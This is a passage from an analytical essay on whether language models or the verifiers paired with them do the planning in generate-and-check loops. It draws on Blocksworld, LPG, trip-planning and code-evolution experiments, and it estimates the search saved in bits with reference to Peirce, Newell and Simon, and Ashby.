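| Mystery Blocksworld | 5 of 50 (10%) | 7.0 |

The 82% is the share of GPT-4's initial failures that it went on to solve with the loop, although later summaries, including one by Kambhampati and colleagues, give it as GPT-4's overall score with the loop. GPT-4 had solved about 34% of the Blocksworld problems at the first attempt, so if the 50 failures tested were typical of the rest, its overall score with the loop would have been about 88%. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4, but the comparison between domains is still useful.

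Misleading names affect VAL no more than they affect a classical planner. In the 2024 study, Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in both versions, in an average of 0.12 seconds. In the loop with VAL, disguising the names cut the share of rescued problems from 82% to 10%. If VAL were doing the planning, the disguise should have made as little difference as it did for Fast Downward. The drop therefore has to come from the proposer, GPT-4, whether it relied on familiar names to retrieve its plans or used them in some other way.

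The two sets of 50 problems weren't identical, but the difference makes the contrast more striking. Valmeekam and colleagues drew each set from problems GPT-4 had failed, which were about two thirds of the ordinary problems and nearly all of the disguised ones. The ordinary set therefore left out the problems GPT-4 found easiest, while the disguised set came from almost the full range, so the disguised problems were, if anything, easier once the names were set aside. VAL's error messages for the disguised problems contained the misleading names too. They were just as accurate as the messages for the ordinary problems, but GPT-4 could make less use of them.

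The 2024 study supports the same conclusion for later models. Valmeekam and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, each paired with a sound verifier, on the same 110 harder Blocksworld problems, whose shortest plans have 20 to 40 steps. o1-preview solved 98.2% within seven rounds of the loop, while the smaller o1-mini solved 10% within four. The researchers stopped each run once further rounds no longer helped much.

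VAL returns an accepted plan with every action exactly where the model put it. A defender of the verifier could argue that it does the planning even though its results depend on the model's proposals, just as a refinery does the refining even though it produces less from poor ore. But a refinery changes the ore, so the comparison does not show that VAL does the planning.

VAL's contribution was to reject failed plans. It discarded about four candidates in the successful Blocksworld runs with GPT-4, whereas the random typist's verifier had to discard about 34 million pages on average.

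### Whether the added part does the work

The step from "the loop succeeds once we add a verifier" to "the verifier does the planning" is the weakest in the argument. Suppose a locksmith cuts keys from memory, and many of them don't fit. He then starts trying each key in the customer's door before handing it over, and every customer gets a key that works. The testing explains the improvement, but the locksmith still cuts the keys, just as a model can still produce the plans in a loop that needs a verifier to succeed.

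The same reasoning also supports the opposite conclusion. VAL alone solves no planning problems, because it never outputs an action. With GPT-4 added, the combination solves 41 of the 50 Blocksworld problems. If we attribute the planning to the added component, GPT-4 is the planner. The answer depends on which component we add last, so we can't use this rule to identify the planner.

In addition to a verifier, the 2023 experiment gave GPT-4 up to fifteen further attempts, with new text in the prompt before each one. Comparing GPT-4's single attempt with the full loop therefore can't show how much the verifier, the extra attempts and the new text each contributed.

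The rule also gives odd results when the model is good. *Verify2Act* (2026) describes a robot that carries out instructions such as "Put the red block to the left of the blue block". A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposed a correct plan on its own in 93% of episodes, and adding a verifier raised this to 100%. By the rule, the verifier did the planning in the roughly one episode in fourteen where it turned failure into success, and the model did it in the rest, even though the loop followed the same procedure in every episode.

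A more careful version of the argument would drop the rule and say that the verifier supplies what the model lacks, the ability to tell good candidates from bad ones. That is a fair description of many loops. But this ability is useful only when at least one candidate is good, and in Mystery Blocksworld usually none were.

### Whether any proposer would do

Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) accept that, with a sound verifier, the loop needs only a generator expressive enough to provide guesses for the domain. But they add that a generator of random strings would be useless in practice, even though it might eventually succeed.

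So the claim that any proposer would work is true only with unlimited time. The proposer makes no difference to whether the loop eventually finds a plan, but it can affect whether the search takes four rounds or thirteen months, which matters a good deal to the user.

The fact that the proposer can be replaced is also weak evidence that it contributes nothing. Many other verifiers, such as a simulator or a person with wooden blocks, could replace VAL, and the loop would return the same kind of plans. If being replaceable disqualified the proposer from being the planner, it would disqualify the verifier too.

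Belcamino and colleagues found that VAL's verdicts were useful for training a small language model only after it had learned from finished plans. They first trained the model on problems from ten domains that a classical planner had solved, then trained it further with VAL's verdicts as a reward. A plan that reached the goal earned 1 point, an executable plan that missed the goal earned 0.1, and a plan with an unsatisfied precondition lost 0.1. They couldn't start this second stage from the untrained model because it wrote so few acceptable plans that there was almost nothing to reward.

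The resulting model solved around 80% of new problems in the ten familiar domains and none in two unfamiliar ones. VAL can judge plans in any domain with a suitable description, and it was just as reliable in the unfamiliar domains, but the model produced no working plans there for it to accept. A verifier's ability to check plans across domains therefore doesn't automatically make the proposer able to find them. This was one small model with one short period of training by reward, so other models might still learn to plan from a verifier's verdicts.

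### The guarantee

The best way to defend the verifier's claim to planning is to concede that it doesn't find the plan and appeal to the warrant test instead, because only the verifier turns the model's guess into a plan that someone may rely on. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati argues along these lines about reasoning in general. He says that a shortcut that happens to give the right answer isn't equivalent to reasoning unless one can also establish from first principles that the answer is correct.

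The practical case for checking a model's plans is strong. Valmeekam and colleagues gave 48 people a Blocksworld problem and a plan for it from GPT-4. Three accepted an incorrect suggestion, and two of those submitted it as their own plan. Blocksworld is among the simplest planning problems, so a wrong plan for a space mission would presumably be harder to spot. Even if a model is right 93% of the time, nothing in its output marks which plans are in the other 7%.

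But the guarantee is only as good as the verifier's model of the world. The system in *Tycho* (2026) learns the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games, writes them as a program, and replays each candidate plan in that program before acting. The replay shows only that the plan is consistent with the learned rules, which may differ from the game's actual rules.

*Verify2Act* also tested a verifier with a different learned model of the world. The robot couldn't get 38% of its plans verified within the budget and carried them out anyway. These unverified plans succeeded 67% of the time, and the verified ones 59%. Some of the failures came from the robot's movements and not its plans, but a user would have had no reason to trust the verified plans more. If the planner is whatever makes plans reliable, then some of the credit for planning belongs to whoever or whatever got the rules right. For VAL, that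 is usually the person who wrote the domain file.

In many real tasks, no critic can give a full guarantee either. Kambhampati and colleagues mention NASA mission planning, where each critic, human or automated, can at best certify that it found no problem in the aspects of a plan it checks. People reasonably rely on such plans, even though the plans have passed only a series of partial checks.

Kambhampati's remark about hunches describes someone who has a hunch and can also establish that it is correct, so it doesn't single out the checker. A person who could check any proof but never thought of one would make little progress in mathematics. Kambhampati's slides use the formula "Solver ≈ Verifier + Search" to argue for connecting language models to verifiers instead of solvers. By that formula, a verifier is a solver without the search. Since the loop finds plans without containing a solver,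 either something else in it does the searching, or the model's proposals are good enough to make most of the search unnecessary.

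## How much of the search the proposals save

A run doesn't record the failing plans that the proposer never writes down, but we can estimate how much search the proposer saves by comparing its success rate with a blind guesser's.

### How many proposals a success takes

Suppose every proposal is an independent draw from the same proposal distribution, and the verifier accepts all working plans and nothing else. The *success probability* p is the chance that a single proposal passes. Let E be the average number of proposals the loop needs. The first proposal always uses one draw. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the loop is back where it began, with E draws still to go on average. Therefore:

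E = 1 + (1 − p)E, so E = 1/p.

The *effective search size* is 1/p, which is 20 for a model that succeeds 5% of the time and about 34 million for the random typist.

Some runs take much longer than the average. The chance that k proposals in a row all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ. To succeed with probability 1 − δ, the loop needs

k ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)).

With p = 0.05, 59 proposals give a 95% chance of success and 90 give a 99% chance. When p is small, the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/p, so a 99% chance takes about 4.6 times the average number of proposals needed for one success.

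Real loops often break the assumption of independence, because backprompts change the proposal distribution and a model at temperature zero may repeat itself.

The effective search size also counts proposals without including their cost. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) gives cost formulas for loops in which generating and checking have separate costs. If each candidate costs g to generate and v to check, every candidate is checked, and each passes with probability p, the average cost of a success is (g + v)/p. A language model costs far more per candidate than a program that strings actions together at random, so it is worth using only if it raises p by a larger factor than it raises g + v.

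### Counting the saving in bits

Search sizes differ so widely that they are easier to compare in bits. Each bit represents one halving of the possibilities, so an effective search size of 1/p is log₂(1/p) bits.

Suppose a planning problem has 20-step plans, with five legal actions available at each step. Of the 5²⁰ (about 95 trillion) possible sequences, 1,000 reach the goal. Picking uniformly among the legal actions succeeds about once in 95 billion attempts, which amounts to about 36.5 bits of search. If a language model proposes a working plan 5% of the time, the effective search size falls to 20, or about 4.3 bits. The proposals therefore save about 32.2 bits, or 88% of the total.

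If p₀ is the blind guesser's success probability, the accounting is:

log₂(1/p₀) = log₂(p/p₀) + log₂(1/p).

The first term on the right is the proposer's contribution. In the example, the model is about 4.8 billion times as likely as the guesser to produce a working plan. The second term is the verifier's contribution. Because the loop returns only plans that work, it is 20 times as likely to return a given working plan as the model is to propose that plan in one attempt.

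The 88% figure depends on the unit. If we count attempts instead of bits, the model saves all but about two ten-billionths of the guesser's work. But on that scale almost any competent proposer would score close to 100%, and the verifier's twentyfold improvement would add almost nothing. Bits avoid this problem, and they also let the two contributions add up to the total.

The loop can be impractical even when the model saves a high share of the search. If a single plan must solve five such problems in a row, and the model's chances on each are independent, its success probability falls to 0.05⁵, or one in 3.2 million. The blind guesser's search also grows fivefold in bits, so the model still saves 88%, but the loop now needs millions of proposals. If the verifier could check each part separately, about 100 proposals would be enough.

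### Averages hide the hard problems

Researchers usually report a model's success rate over a whole set of problems, and using that rate as p for every problem can greatly overestimate how many of them repeated draws will solve. Suppose that p is 0.5 on half the problems and 0.001 on the other half. The mean is about 0.25, and if p had that value on every problem, 15 draws would solve about 99% of them. With the actual values, 15 draws solve nearly all the easy problems and about 1.5% of the hard ones, or about 51% overall.

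The mean success probability is just as misleading about the amount of search. The average is 501 draws per problem, because the easy problems take two draws and the hard ones a thousand, whereas an estimate based on the mean of 0.25 would be four. To solve 95% of the set, the loop would have to allow about 2,300 draws per problem.

Success probabilities vary a great deal in practice. Dughmi and colleagues studied competition mathematics and programming problems, using only those for which at least one of the model's sampled answers was correct. They compared fixed budgets with an adaptive method that starts small and generates and checks more candidates as failures accumulate. The smallest fixed budget that solved every problem used 2.9 times as much computation as the adaptive method on the mathematics problems and 5.5 times as much on the programming problems. These aren't planning problems,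 but the same arithmetic applies. An estimate of how much search the proposals save should therefore calculate the saving for each problem from its own p, then average the savings.

### Searching for programs instead of plans

The clearest analysis of the saving concerns learning programs, not action plans. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a language model can find a short program that explains a set of labelled examples. (ERM, or empirical risk minimization, means choosing the rule that makes the fewest errors on the examples.) One could try every program in order of length, but an alphabet of |Σ| symbols gives |Σ|ᴸ strings of length L. Even for ten characters from the standard 128-character set, that is about 10²¹ strings.

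Singhal and colleagues have the model propose programs after seeing half the examples. An ordinary computer then runs each program on the other half and keeps the one with the fewest errors. If p is the chance that a proposal is accurate enough, the model replaces the exponential search size |Σ|ᴸ with 1/p. Their theorem asks for at least

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (−ln(1 − p))

proposals. This is the earlier formula with a 2 in place of the 1, because the theorem divides the allowed risk δ between two kinds of failure. The model may never propose a good program, or the held-out examples may favour a bad one.

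VAL checks a plan exactly, so the second risk doesn't arise there. But a program's score on 100 held-out examples only estimates its true accuracy, so the theorem adds a margin of error. With five proposals and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 35 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees much less than the experiments achieved.

For each of 13 tasks, the model saw 100 labelled examples, and the checker held back another 100. The model could submit up to five programs and got no feedback from the checker. The table shows results for GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model, on inputs of length 100. Guessing would score about 50%.

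| Rule behind the labels | Program, no tools | Program, with tools | Direct answers, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the number of 1s is odd | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| The same, counting only ten unknown positions | 50.4% | 100% | 79% |
| Whether two kinds of brackets match up | 79.9% | 100% | 59% |
| Whether a number is prime | 52.9% | 100% | 62% |
| Whether the number plus 47 is prime | 64.0% | 80.6% | 56% |
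| A parity computed with the hash function SHA-256 | 50.2% | 50.1% | 46% |

With tools, the model's programs were perfect on ten of the 13 tasks. Small language models that Singhal and colleagues trained conventionally on the same 200 examples stayed near chance on most tasks. One was still near chance on the task with ten unknown positions after training on 100,000 examples.

These results are accuracies, which don't give p directly but do limit how small it can be. If p were 1%, five draws would include a success only about 5% of the time. One success in five draws is good evidence that p is above 1%, and ten perfect scores make a tiny value on those tasks very unlikely. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, so a blind guesser would have almost no chance of finding the right ones in five attempts.

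A single proposal may contain a good deal of search. With tools, the model could write code, run it and inspect the failures before submitting anything. Without tools, it scored no better than chance on the ten-position task. Singhal and colleagues conclude that much of the gain comes from this search with programs. In one trace they show, the model was given examples of prime and non-prime numbers. It tried rules about last digits and digit sums, moved on to remainders, and ended with a standard test for primes. The outer loop counts all of that as one draw. A low 1/p means less work for the verifier, but some of that work may have moved inside the proposer. If the proposer ran its own tests, some of the saving came from those tests rather than from good guesses.

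Singhal and colleagues expect p to fall as programs get longer, combine more parts or look less like the model's training data. The same is probably true of plans.

### Peirce and the odds against science

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar argument about scientists in 1901, in a passage reprinted in *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (2013). He observed that disproving just one hypothesis can take several able people their whole working lives, and that the possible hypotheses may be infinite in number. So for many questions we might as well give up unless people have some power of guessing right, which would let them reach the true hypothesis after a few tries and leave most of the others unexamined. In *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923), a posthumous collection, he imagines physicists testing theories haphazardly. If each theory took half a century to test and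 there were trillions of them, physics would have little prospect of advancing.

Peirce also thought that at least a million facts might be connected with a surprising observation, and twenty yes-or-no questions can single out one object among about a million. Someone guessing at random, without repeating a failed guess, would make about half a million wrong conjectures on average before the right one. Avoiding repeats halves the number of guesses, which saves only one bit. But by Peirce's count, scientists had made fewer than twenty false conjectures on even the hardest mysteries of nature. They had reduced a search of about 20 bits to one of about four.

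His count probably exaggerates their skill. It covers only puzzles that somebody solved, and the historical record leaves out conjectures that scientists dropped before telling anyone. The same problem arises when a model tests its own programs before submitting one, because we don't see the programs it rejected.

Peirce warned against expecting too much of any single guess. In a manuscript from the same year, which Faunce (2019) transcribed in *C. S. Peirce, Excerpts from MS 692*, he says that a hundred good guessers may find the truth over centuries even if one person's first guess is no more likely to be true than false. He thought even Archimedes and Galileo succeeded only because they broke their guesses into small, nearly self-evident pieces. In the five-part task above, checking the parts separately likewise helps, cutting the search from 3.2 million proposals to about 100.

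Peirce says that the power of guessing matters only in choosing which hypothesis to test, so testing is still necessary. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903) he complains that hypotheses are very numerous while verification is slow and costly. He would test a hypothesis that takes two or three days before one that takes a month, even if the quicker one seems much less likely. This makes sense if the aim is to find the truth in the least time, because a test that takes a tenth of the time is worth doing first unless its hypothesis is less than a tenth as likely.

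Scholars disagree about which part of this process Peirce meant by "abduction", his name for the step that introduces a hypothesis. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, describes one reading in which abduction means generating hypotheses by instinct and another in which it means ranking the available ones by how much they deserve testing. Both would reduce the number of tests, but in the second reading some of the reduction comes from a step between the proposer and the verifier.

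### Newell and Simon, and Ashby

In their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, described problem solving in almost the same terms as the loop of proposing and checking. They said that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible ones. A system shows intelligence to the extent that it makes real solutions appear early in the generator's output. The amount of search therefore doesn't measure intelligence, since a system that knows enough can go straight to its goal.

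One of their examples is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A poor generator would try one number after another for X. A better one subtracts CX from both sides, then B, and then divides by A − C. No step changes the equation's solution, so part of the test is built into the generator, which never produces expressions that would fail that part. A language model that had learned never to pick up a block with another on top of it would save the verifier work in the same way.

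Newell and Simon's second example is chess. They said that grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches, while some programs explored a million. They attributed much of a master's skill to recognizing perhaps 50,000 patterns, each of which suggests suitable moves. They noted that search in chess evaluates moves instead of generating complete solutions, so the comparison with the loop is loose. They doubted that brute-force search was a promising route to good chess, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second, so checking that is fast enough can make up for a less selective generator.

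No proposer can help if solutions lie randomly among the candidates, because there is no pattern to detect and one system can outperform another only by luck. The SHA-256 task is close to this case. A short program produces the labels, but the hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that the examples give almost no clue to the rule. Every method Singhal and colleagues tried performed near chance.

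The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby seems at first to give the checker more credit than the proposer. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (1956), he claims that nothing is easier than generating new ideas, since a kaleidoscope or a noisy vacuum tube will do it, and that a genius is remarkable for his skill in winnowing the possibilities. He therefore proposes connecting a source of random variation to a device that rejects everything except a solution. His own machine, the Homeostat, worked this way, running through a random collection of about 300,000 settings until it reached one that kept its four needles stable in the middle.

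Ashby's arrangement is the random typist with a verifier, and it has the same weakness. He estimates that picking the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 out of random symbols takes about 73 bits of selection. He gets around this by noting that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air change direction so often that, under a suitable code, they spell out the equation over a hundred thousand times a second, but no verifier could read that fast.

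Ashby's account of how children learn mathematics suggests a better solution. A doodling child may write a correct equation by accident, but will just as readily write a wrong one. With some mathematical experience, the child stops producing the wrong ones and becomes, in Ashby's terms, less productive and more selective. The selection now happens before the child writes, so nobody needs to cross out errors. If problem solving is selection, as Ashby believed, a good proposer does some of the selecting.

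### Saved compared with what?

One objection to the 88% is that it depends on the choice of blind guesser. Ashby noticed the same difficulty. In his example, a man and his secretary both select the same plumber, Green. The man chooses between the two plumbers he knows, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

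The next table keeps the invented 20-step problem and the model with p = 0.05, which leaves 4.3 bits of search, and changes only the alternative compared with the model. The random text consists of 200 tokens (the word fragments models write in) from a vocabulary of 100,000, with one acceptable wording for each plan. The heuristics are rules like those classical planners use to estimate how far a state is from the goal, and their success probabilities are invented.

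| Alternative to the model | Search it leaves | Share the model saves |
|---|---|---|
| Random text | 3,312 bits | 99.9% |
| Random legal actions | 36.5 bits | 88% |
| A weak heuristic, p = 0.001 | 10.0 bits | 57% |
| A good heuristic, p = 0.5 | 1.0 bit | None; the model adds 3.3 bits |

The choice of baseline matters just as much in the three-block problem. The typist, who picks from all 18 actions at every step, faces about 25 bits of search. Someone who picks only from the currently possible actions has two or three options at each step of the correct plan and finds it once in 216 attempts, which is 7.8 bits. More than two thirds of the typist's search therefore consists of avoiding impossible actions. A model could save all of that by learning the rules of Blocksworld, without knowing how to reach the goal.

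So no single percentage measures the proposer's contribution. But the choice of baseline doesn't affect the 4.3 bits left for the verifier, or the difference between two models on the same problem. For the proposer's share, random legal actions seem a fair default, because the prompt already states the rules and the question is what the model adds to them. If a classical planner is available, a user deciding whether to pay for a language model should compare the two directly.

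### Saving search without planning

A perfect lookup table would have p = 1 and save every bit without planning anything at run time. Counting the bits saved can therefore show that the proposals contain information about which plans work, but not that the proposer plans in the sense of the inference test.

That still shows the model does more than guess, if "guessing" means doing no better than chance. Newell and Simon wouldn't have disqualified a proposer for relying on memory either, since they thought a chess master's stored patterns could replace search.

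### Whether training paid for the saving

The last objection is that the model saves search now only because someone did the searching earlier. Its training data contains plans that people worked out, and developers may also have trained it on a verifier's verdicts, as Belcamino and colleagues did. Ashby's own principle in *What is an intelligent machine?* supports the objection. He holds that selecting better than chance requires receiving and processing information. By that principle, a model that saves 32 bits of search must have received that information from somewhere.

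Peirce gave a similar explanation of human guessing. He thought people guess well about nature because the laws of nature formed their minds, much as a newly hatched chick begins pecking at food within minutes, without first trying random ways to satisfy its hunger. Newell and Simon joked that their algebra program could find a solution without having known it in a previous existence, as Plato's theory of recollection would require, but a language model's training comes rather close to being such an existence.

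The model may still contribute at run time, even though the objection is right about where the information came from. Chess masters also learned their patterns earlier, from teachers, books and lost games, and we still credit them with the moves they find. If earlier learning disqualified a proposer from planning, it would disqualify experienced people too.

Ashby also explains how a second stage can do more selecting than the first. A gardener makes one selection when he chooses a sieve, which then separates thousands of stones from the soil. He deserves credit for choosing the sieve, even though he didn't sort the stones himself. Similarly, training can give a model a general ability to propose good plans without fixing the answer to each problem in advance.

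The strength of this reply depends on what the model learned in training. If the training data contained the same problem, or a copy with different block names, someone else solved it and the model only returned the answer. If the problem is new, training supplied general information and the model had to apply it to the particular start and goal. Success on new problems is therefore better evidence that the model does some of the planning than success on familiar ones.

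The total cost also includes training the model. Training a large language model just to solve Blocksworld problems would be absurd, because Fast Downward solves them in a fraction of a second. The expense makes more sense when millions of people use the same model to generate plans, programs and itineraries, because the cost is spread over all those uses.

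## Experiments that replace the proposer or the search around it

The effective search size, 1/p, measures how good a model's proposals are, but not how much worse the loop would perform if something else made them. Researchers can test that by replacing one component, keeping the rest the same and comparing the results.

### What a swap can show

Suppose one proposer gets a plan right 5% of the time and a worse one gets it right 0.001% of the time. With a sound verifier and 15 independent attempts, the better proposer solves about 54% of problems and the worse one 0.015%. Compared with a single unchecked attempt, repeated attempts with verification raise the better proposer's success rate by 49 percentage points and the worse one's by almost nothing. Replacing the better proposer with the worse one therefore lowers the success rate by about 5 points on a single attempt, but by about 54 points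 with verification and 15 attempts. So a swap experiment measures how much a component adds relative to its replacement, when combined with the particular other components in the system.

Swapping one proposer for another can also fail to reveal real differences between them. If the problems are so easy that every proposer solves them, or so hard that none does, all the proposers get the same score.

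A swap also doesn't show directly which component plans. A drop in scores may only mean that the loop needs the replaced component, as it needs electricity. Scores can also hold steady when the replaced component did plan, as they would if a perfect lookup table replaced a model that reasoned its way to every answer. Swaps are more useful for ruling out supposed evidence of planning. If a random generator does as well as the model in the same loop, the loop's success is no evidence that the model plans.

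### A planner with a head start

LPG, a planner that Alfonso Gerevini and Ivan Serina published in 2002, starts from a rough "seed" plan and repairs its flaws until the plan works. In their 2023 experiments, Valmeekam and colleagues varied only the seed, using an empty plan, a random plan of the same length as the language model's, or the language model's own plan. The table gives the average number of search steps LPG took and the average length of its final plans.

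| Domain and model | Steps, empty seed | Steps, random seed | Steps, model's seed | Length, empty seed | Length, random seed | Length, model's seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 15.8 | 20.1 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.8 |
| Blocksworld, InstructGPT-3 | 15.8 | 20.1 | 14.5 | 8.5 | 9.6 | 11.7 |
| Logistics, GPT-4 | 77.5 | 144.4 | 51.3 | 23.7 | 32.7 | 32.2 |
| Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 11.5 |

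In ordinary Blocksworld, LPG took 44% fewer search steps when it started from GPT-4's plans than when it started from nothing. With plans from InstructGPT-3, an older OpenAI model, it took only 8% fewer. Random plans made the search longer, presumably because LPG had to undo them, so the measured benefit of GPT-4's plans depends on what replaces them. In Mystery Blocksworld, where the actions have misleading names, LPG took a fifth fewer steps with GPT-4's plans than with random plans, but slightly more steps than with no plan.

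Part of the reduction in steps in Blocksworld came from the roughly one third of problems where GPT-4's plan was already correct and needed no repair. If LPG took no steps on those, it averaged about 13.5 on the rest, which isn't far below its average of 15.8 from an empty seed. But the rest were probably harder than average, so LPG would have taken more than 15.8 steps on them from an empty seed.

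But LPG's final plans were longer when it started from GPT-4's plan than when it started from nothing, by about 27% in Blocksworld and 36% in Logistics. LPG wasn't optimizing for shorter plans, so it may have kept unnecessary steps that a fresh search would have avoided.

LPG, unlike the validator VAL, can find plans by itself, and it reached a valid plan from every kind of seed. GPT-4 was therefore unnecessary here, although its seeds somewhat reduced the search LPG had to do. GPT-4 did part of the planning in ordinary Blocksworld and almost none in the disguised version, according to the search test.

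Valmeekam and colleagues also compared 48 people who saw a plan from GPT-4 with 49 who didn't, and found no significant difference in accuracy, time or mental effort. With groups of that size, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Most people can also solve these problems unaided (39 out of 50 did in a separate test), so a suggestion could help them less than it could help LPG.

### Three models, one set of critics

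Gundawar and colleagues tested three models as the proposer in the loop they built in 2024, with the same critics and the same limit of ten iterations. The tasks were TravelPlanner and three from a benchmark called Natural Plan. "Trip planning" asks for a route through three to ten cities that fits the available flights and the required lengths of stay. "Meeting planning" asks the model to meet as many friends as possible, given where and when each is free. "Calendar scheduling" asks for a time when everyone can attend a meeting. Each cell shows the share of problems solved with a single prompt, then with the loop.

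| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 2.8% → 15.0% | 8.3% → 23.9% | 4.4% → 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 6.2% → 12.1% | 3.4% → 40.0% | 39.4% → 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 32.8% → 51.9% | 49.1% → 59.8% | 57.1% → 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 36.9% → 61.6% | 56.1% → 83.3% | 72.9% → 88.8% |

The loop improved every model's results on every task, but the models still performed differently. With the same critics, one model succeeded at trip planning 12% of the time and another 47%. Like the results on the disguised Blocksworld problems, this is evidence against crediting the critics with the planning.

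In trip planning, GPT-4o did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini with a single prompt, but in the loop it solved more than three times as many problems. Perhaps GPT-4o often made a small mistake that it could fix once a critic pointed it out, while GPT-4o-mini made mistakes that it couldn't fix. GPT-4o's gain came almost entirely from shorter trips. On the 200 problems with ten cities, it went from no correct answers to six.

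The same thing happened in the 2024 study by Valmeekam and colleagues, which tested OpenAI's o1 models on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. Working alone, o1-preview solved 12.7% of the problems and o1-mini 10.9%. In a loop with a sound verifier, o1-preview solved 43.6% and o1-mini only 12.7%. As on the harder Blocksworld problems, o1-preview had seven rounds and o1-mini four. A model's score on a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is as a proposer.

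That study also contains a much-cited cost comparison. On calendar scheduling, GPT-4o-mini reached 97% in a loop of up to 50 iterations, and running the whole test set cost $2.48. The reasoning model o1-mini reached 94% on its own for $2.70. The comparison is useful for choosing between the two systems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the model, because GPT-4o-mini also had a verifier and many more attempts.

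Calendar scheduling also requires only a very small search. If meetings start on the hour or half hour during an eight-hour day, a five-day week has at most 80 possible starting times. A simple program with no language model could submit each of them to the critic. The cheap model's success within 50 attempts is therefore weak evidence that it can plan, and the result doesn't carry over to problems with trillions of candidates.

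### Sampling without the search machinery

Newer experiments of this kind mostly involve programs and proofs. Besides the model and the checker, many of the systems have a search procedure that selects what goes into the model's next prompt. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve and the open-source ShinkaEvolve keep a collection of programs, choose some for their scores and variety, and prompt language models to improve them.

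One standard problem in these experiments is to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. The model writes a program that outputs the centres and radii. A short checking program then tests whether any circles overlap or stick out of the square, and adds up the radii.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, tested whether the elaborate search procedure is worth having. They compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem. Plain sampling sends the model the same prompt about 2,000 times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling starts with a batch of 20 programs from the same prompt. For each program in the next batch, the model also sees three programs picked at random from those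 in the previous batch that ran successfully. After ten batches, the process starts again from scratch.

Plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. On circle packing, ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, sequential sampling 2.63590 and plain sampling 2.632. Small differences can matter in these problems, but ShinkaEvolve's lead is tiny for a procedure with dozens of settings to tune.

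The comparison has weaknesses. ShinkaEvolve had only one run on each problem because the runs were expensive, so luck may have affected the counts. It also used a mix of Gemini 2.5 models, some of them cheaper, while the simple methods used only the strongest. Plain sampling lost on five problems, so it did not clearly win. The safest conclusion is that most of the performance remains without the search procedure.

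Gideoni and colleagues got similar results on other tasks. On ten difficult optimization tasks, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten machine-learning competitions, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, but plain sampling matched or beat it on only two. Programs for these competitions almost never ran on the first attempt, so Gideoni and colleagues had to add a step where the model corrected its program until it worked. They also mention a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems, with budgets of hundreds of dollars per experiment.

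These experiments all keep the checker. Even plain sampling needs it to pick the best of 2,000 programs, but the scores don't influence later proposals. The results therefore count against giving the search procedure much of the credit on these problems, and they support the view that the proposer does most of the search by making good proposals. They don't count against crediting the checker.

One of the experiments did vary the check. Each system designed procedures for answering competition mathematics questions, where a procedure might call a small model several times and combine its answers. A candidate's score came from 30 questions, each asked three times, so luck had a large effect, and the search methods tended to choose procedures that had been lucky. The chosen procedures' accuracy dropped by more than 10% on the next year's questions, and taking the most common of several answers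 did better than any of them. Gideoni and colleagues then re-tested the most promising candidates from plain sampling on more questions. With this stricter check, plain sampling found a procedure about as good as taking the most common of ten answers. The proposer hadn't changed, so the improvement came from the stricter check.

### Where the machinery helped

Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CODEEVOLVE*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about search. Using the same open model throughout, Qwen3-Coder-30B, they compared their full search procedure with a simpler version and with repeated prompting from the same starting point. The full procedure had the best average results on all their benchmarks. On the problem of packing 32 circles into the square, it was the only one of the three to beat AlphaEvolve's published result.

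The two teams used different baselines. Repeated prompting in CodeEvolve gives the model the same starting program every time, and CodeEvolve normally prompts for edits to a program. Gideoni and colleagues requested complete new programs, which leaves more room for variety. The teams also used different models. A strong model may often write a good program in one go, while a weaker one may need to build on earlier attempts. When Assumpção and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve with Qwen, its best result for 26 circles was 2.616, compared with 2.63598 with the Gemini models in the other study. Different settings and budgets could also explain some of that gap.

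Neither Qwen nor Gemini 2.5 was the better proposer overall in CodeEvolve, since Qwen did better on four of the nine problems and Gemini on five. On the problem of packing 26 circles, Qwen beat AlphaEvolve's result after about 900 calls, which cost roughly $6 in total, while Gemini took about 400 calls, which cost roughly $35.

Search made a much bigger difference in *ProofEvolve*, a system that writes proofs that a computer can check line by line. *ProofEvolve* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved none of the problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an American university competition, in 16 independent attempts at each. With the search system around it, the same model solved 71.2%. Sixteen attempts is few, but if each had even a 0.1% chance of success on every problem, they would solve about 1.6% of the problems. The typical chance was probably lower, so plain sampling would have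 needed thousands of attempts per problem.

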